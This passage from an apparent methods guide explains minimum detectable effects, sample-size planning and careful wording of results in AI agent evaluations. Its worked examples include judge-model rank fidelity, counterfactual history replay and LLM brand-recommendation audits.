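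Readers can learn from the disclosure which value is missing, why, and whether it is larger or smaller than the value for 25 trajectories. They can also estimate it. In the two-level formula, the MDE is proportional to 1/√n, so the value for 21 trajectories should be about 9% larger than the value for 25. With 35 turns per trajectory and a true spread of 0.15, the MDE is 0.174 for 21 trajectories and 0.160 for 25.

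A final sample size of 21 was also foreseeable. The Qwen analysis had kept 37 of 50 trajectories, and applying the same rate to 28 Llama trajectories gives 21. An earlier Llama run, which Zhang repeated because of an error in the prompt format, had kept only 18. One of the two prepared values was for 30 trajectories, more than the study contained.

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing down the MDE in advance as a function of n. For a median of correlations, this function is a constant divided by √n, so one formula covers every possible n. Because they have already fixed the formula and its other inputs, they can't choose a convenient value when they fill in the realised n.

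### Before the run

The order of these decisions matters because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. **Endpoint.** Write the rule that turns the raw records into one number, including how it treats ties.
2. **Unit of analysis.** State what n counts: trajectories, tasks, training seeds or something else.
3. **Exclusions.** List the conditions that remove a trajectory, and use a pilot or an earlier study to predict how many will remain.
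4. **MDE curve.** Calculate the MDE for every n from the number of trajectories collected down to the worst plausible number left.
5. **Smallest effect of interest.** Choose it on practical grounds, then find where the curve crosses it. If the expected n is too small, collect more trajectories or make the endpoint descriptive.
6. **Descriptive estimates.** List the numbers that the study will report without using them to accept or reject a claim.

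Zhang's training experiment shows why an MDE should be reported with its unit of analysis. The MDE is about 11.8 points for comparing two individual trained agents on the same 128 tasks, and between 7.8 and 36.4 points for comparing training methods over three seeds. If Zhang had treated the results from three seeds as 384 independent pairs of task outcomes, the MDE would have been 7.0 points, lower than any of the six correct values.

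The same experiment had a practical margin of 3 points, less than half the smallest MDE. An MDE curve can reveal such a mismatch before anyone pays for the training, but only if its assumptions about variability are realistic.

### When the planned MDE is wrong

Zhang had a rule for adding seeds if power was too low. To apply it, Zhang estimated variability from the agents trained only on final outcomes, whose success rates differed between seeds by about half a point. Zhang treated this figure as an upper limit for the paired comparisons, but the actual standard deviations of those comparisons were 7.6 to 35 times as large. With the assumed variability, the MDEs would have been about 1 point, so the calculation showed full power and the rule never triggered.

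Arithmetic errors can also make an MDE wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes an experiment on why agents fail late in long tasks. The experiment would restore an agent's environment to some point in a run, change only the history that the agent sees, and let it continue. For example, it would compare a history that contains the agent's own errors with one in which those errors are corrected.

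An earlier draft by Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave the main comparisons an MDE of 4 to 5 points. They now say that this figure does not follow from their formula and give 8 to 10 points instead. The paper states its inputs, so readers can check the new figure. The design has 288 restored states from 144 tasks, with three continuations per state in each condition, which makes 864 continuations per condition, or six per task. With an intracluster correlation of 0.2, the correction for clustering halves the 864 continuations to 432 effective observations. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a difference is √(0.5/432), or 3.4 points, and the MDE is 9.5 points.

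This calculation assumes that outcomes from the same state are uncorrelated between conditions. A positive correlation would lower the MDE, but halving the MDE would require a correlation of about 0.75. Pakhomov and Nijkamp set aside an assumption of this kind until a pilot can measure the correlation. The revision also raised the MDEs for the smaller parts of the design from 8–12 points to roughly 20 or more.

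After the correction, the design could no longer support some of the planned claims. Several comparisons had equivalence margins of 5 points, but at the planned sample size a 90% interval would extend 5 to 6 points on either side of the estimate, so it would almost never fit within the margins. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that these margins require about 1,500 effective pairs. This is slightly optimistic, because that number gives a standard equivalence test about 73% power. They kept the margins and stated that the design could establish only the direction of the main effects. This was better than widening the margins, because a 5-point difference is just as important when the MDE is larger.

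The researchers also kept, as a secondary endpoint, an imprecise ratio that estimates how much of the decline in success over a run comes from errors in the history. Its 95% interval would extend about 0.55 on either side of the estimate. To claim that errors explain less than half of the decline, they would need an upper limit below 0.5, which would require an estimate below −0.05. A negative share would be hard to interpret, so the ratio is unsuitable for deciding the main claim.

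Nobody has run this experiment yet, so the correction cost nothing except the claims it removed.

### After the run

1. **Realised n.** Give it separately for each endpoint, with the reason for every loss.
2. **MDE.** Read it from the curve at the realised n. If the data vary more or less than expected, add a second value based on the observed standard error. (This is not observed power, because the estimate does not enter the calculation.)
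3. **Estimate and interval.** Report both for every endpoint on the list, whether or not the result is significant.
4. **Undefined cases.** Count them and say where they occurred.
5. **Deviations.** Say what changed, when, and which results the researchers had already seen.

For the Llama model, Zhang's plan required at least 20 of 27 trajectories to be complete before analysis. The replay ran out of its allotted computing time with 15 of 28 complete. Zhang first withheld the analysis, then allowed it as an explicit exception and labelled the results as based on partial coverage. The exception used a looser rule about the number of usable turns, which 26 trajectories met. Five of those had constant replay contrasts, which left 21.

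Counts are more informative here than a pass or fail. Zhang's check for uneven coverage flagged a group of trajectories if the interval for the group's coverage excluded the overall rate. All the missing turns were in the group of longest trajectories, but this group also supplied most of the data, so its interval was bound to contain the overall rate and, as Zhang points out, the check could not have flagged it.

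The timing of a change matters because it affects how much freedom the researchers had. In a separate experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored snapshots of an agent's environment behave like the original run. After seeing the first results, they added a version with a different random seed for each state, and they made it the primary version after seeing both sets of results. At two rates of tool failure, 9 and 20 of 24 states diverged from the original run in the new version, compared with 18 and 24 in the first. They disclose the change and both sets of results, so readers can see that the change did not favour the more dramatic numbers.

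### A worked report

Suppose a team collects 28 trajectories from a coding agent. A judge model scores every turn, and the team measures replay contrasts at 30 turns per trajectory. The primary endpoint is the judge's median rank fidelity. The team decides that a judge with a median below 0.20 would not be worth using.

With an assumed true spread of 0.15, the two-level formula gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 0.84/√n, where n is the number of usable trajectories. The study needs at least 18 usable trajectories to reach an MDE of 0.20. All 28 trajectories would give an MDE of 0.16, but three runs crash and four have constant contrasts, leaving 21 and an MDE of 0.18. The observed correlations vary about as much as the team expected.

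| Estimate | Role | Usable trajectories | MDE | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's median rank fidelity | Primary | 21 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.37 |
| Correlation between run length and rank fidelity | Descriptive | 21 | 0.59 | 0.08 | −0.38 to 0.50 |
| Median rank fidelity on bug fixes minus that on new features | Descriptive | 12 and 9 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.49 |
| Median change in rank fidelity when the judge sees the outcome | Descriptive | 19 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 |

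The last row has two fewer trajectories because the judge, once it knew the outcome, gave every turn in them the same score. The intervals and MDEs use normal approximations. The team could describe the four results badly or well:

| Estimate | Faulty sentence | Sound sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity | "The judge identifies the turns that matter." | "The judge's scores tended to rise with the replay contrasts (median correlation 0.24, interval 0.11 to 0.37), but the true median may be below the 0.20 we consider useful." |
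| Run length | "Run length had no effect on the judge's performance." | "We cannot tell whether the judge does better or worse on longer runs (correlation 0.08, interval −0.38 to 0.50)." |
| Task type | "There was a trend towards better performance on bug fixes (p = 0.08)." | "The median was 0.23 higher on bug fixes, but with 12 and 9 trajectories the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.49." |
| Seeing the outcome | "The results are consistent with the judge benefiting from knowing the outcome." | "The median change was 0.05, and the interval of −0.12 to 0.22 includes both harm and benefit." |

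Although the primary result is significant and larger than its MDE, it still needs careful wording. It shows that the judge's scores are related to the contrasts, but the interval includes values too small to be useful by the team's standard.

### "No effect", "trend towards" and "consistent with"

Reporting "no effect" after failing to detect one amounts to claiming that none exists. Zhang's rules for the training experiment required the word "inconclusive" and ruled out "no difference". Agents trained on implicit credit did 2.3 points worse than agents trained on shuffled credit. The interval ran from −15.9 to 11.2, so a double-digit gain or loss was still possible, which "no difference" would have hidden.

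"Trend towards" suggests that more data would make the result significant. In the invented study, the p-value for task type is 0.08. If the true difference is zero and the team adds a second sample of the same size, the combined p-value has roughly a three-in-four chance of being higher than 0.08. Anyone who uses the phrase also assumes that the p-value is right.

A p-value of 0.089 can mislead, as an example from *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows. The paper studies audits in which researchers repeatedly ask a language model the same question and count the brands it recommends. When asked for gift ideas, Google's Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands per answer for male recipients and 12.9 for female ones, a difference with a p-value of 0.089. But the questions covered only two male and two female relations, such as husband and wife. A permutation test that treated the relation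 as the unit gave a p-value of 0.67, and the lowest possible value with four relations was 0.33. A second method of counting brands in the same answers gave 7.9 for male recipients and 8.2 for female ones. Żatuchin treats the difference as descriptive.

An imprecise estimate is consistent with many values, so describing it as "consistent with" one of them is usually accurate but incomplete. In Zhang's Llama data, for example, the rate at which the signs of credit and contrast agreed is consistent with the 50% expected by chance, but about equally consistent with 40%. Writers who use the phrase should also name the most important alternative in the interval, or just give the interval.

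### Rereading studies with five repeats

A new power calculation can change how much weight readers should give earlier results. Researchers asked each question five times in several published brand audits, including three by Żatuchin's research group. Żatuchin discloses a link to a company that sells a product based on the audit method. Żatuchin simulated the simplest audit, which compares two conditions using one model and one prompt.

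The effect size was Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one condition has a higher count than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower count. A value of 0.474 counts as large. With five answers per condition, the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, had a power of 0.15 to 0.19 to detect an effect of this size, and a t test on the log counts had a power of 0.17 to 0.23. Reaching 80% power required 15 to 25 answers per condition.

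A non-significant result from such a comparison therefore does little to distinguish a large effect from no effect. The Mann-Whitney test gives a non-significant result 81% to 85% of the time when there is a large effect and 96% to 99% of the time when there is none. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the large effect a probability of about 46%.

Significant results, by contrast, can exaggerate the effect. With five answers in each group and no ties, a Mann-Whitney test can reach significance only when the observed δ is at least 0.84. When the test detects a true δ of 0.474, the estimate is therefore at least 77% too large.

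Some claims in the earlier studies are still worth considering. When Żatuchin pooled eight prompts and three models in each simulated test, three answers from each model to each prompt were enough for 80% power to detect a large effect. Żatuchin calls the pooled figures an upper bound on power, because each test combines answers from all the prompts and models. Claims based on a single prompt need re-examining much more urgently than claims pooled over many prompts.

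Five answers per question can be enough to measure differences between very different questions, but may be useless for comparing versions of the same question. In a study of 250 questions and three models, Żatuchin estimated that 96% of the variation in five-answer averages reflected real differences between combinations of model and question. For five versions of one gift question, put to a single model, the estimate was only 27%, with an interval from 0% to 52%.

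Żatuchin had to correct this assessment too. The first version of the paper gave power values of 0.44 and 0.23 for five repeats, but no code in the project's repositories calculates them. It also recommended fixed numbers of repeats based on reliability figures from synthetic data, which the analysis notebook had loaded instead of the real data. The second version withdraws both the power values and the recommendations. Publishing the code or formula behind a power calculation makes such mistakes easier to find.

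Going from five to ten repeats would add $18.75 to an audit of 250 questions on three models, by Żatuchin's estimate, so cost was not a strong reason to stop at five. The extra repeats would raise the power for a large effect in a single comparison to between 0.43 and 0.63.

### Whether to publish small studies

Long agent runs are expensive, so some studies will remain small. The best reason to publish them is that other researchers can combine the results. In the invented study, the difference between task types has a standard error of 0.13 and an MDE of 0.37. Combining four similar studies would lower the MDE to about 0.18, if they measured the same endpoint on comparable agents and tasks.

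Pooling works only if researchers also publish their non-significant estimates. Significant estimates from small studies tend to be exaggerated, and combining only those would narrow the interval around an exaggerated value without correcting it. A descriptive estimate with a wide interval is therefore worth publishing even when it supports no conclusion by itself.

Readers may treat descriptive estimates as findings. If a study reports 20 independent descriptive estimates and none of the effects are real, there is still a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero, so a reader who looks for the most striking row will often find one that looks like a real effect.

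A precise descriptive number can still mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a set of attacks on AI agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones (interval 80.1% to 89.4%) had arrived through responses from online services rather than through local files. That share mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because 84.6% of all the test cases they could classify used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02). They kept the share as a description of the dataset and drew no conclusion about which route is more dangerous.

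The benefits of publication outweigh this risk if authors keep descriptive estimates out of the title and abstract, put them in a table that states their role, and avoid marking some of them as significant. Authors should also release the value for each trajectory and the code that produced the summary. Zhang discloses two older medians that nobody can recalculate because the original procedure is missing, and bases no claims on them. Other researchers can't safely pool such numbers because they can't check which trajectories went into them.
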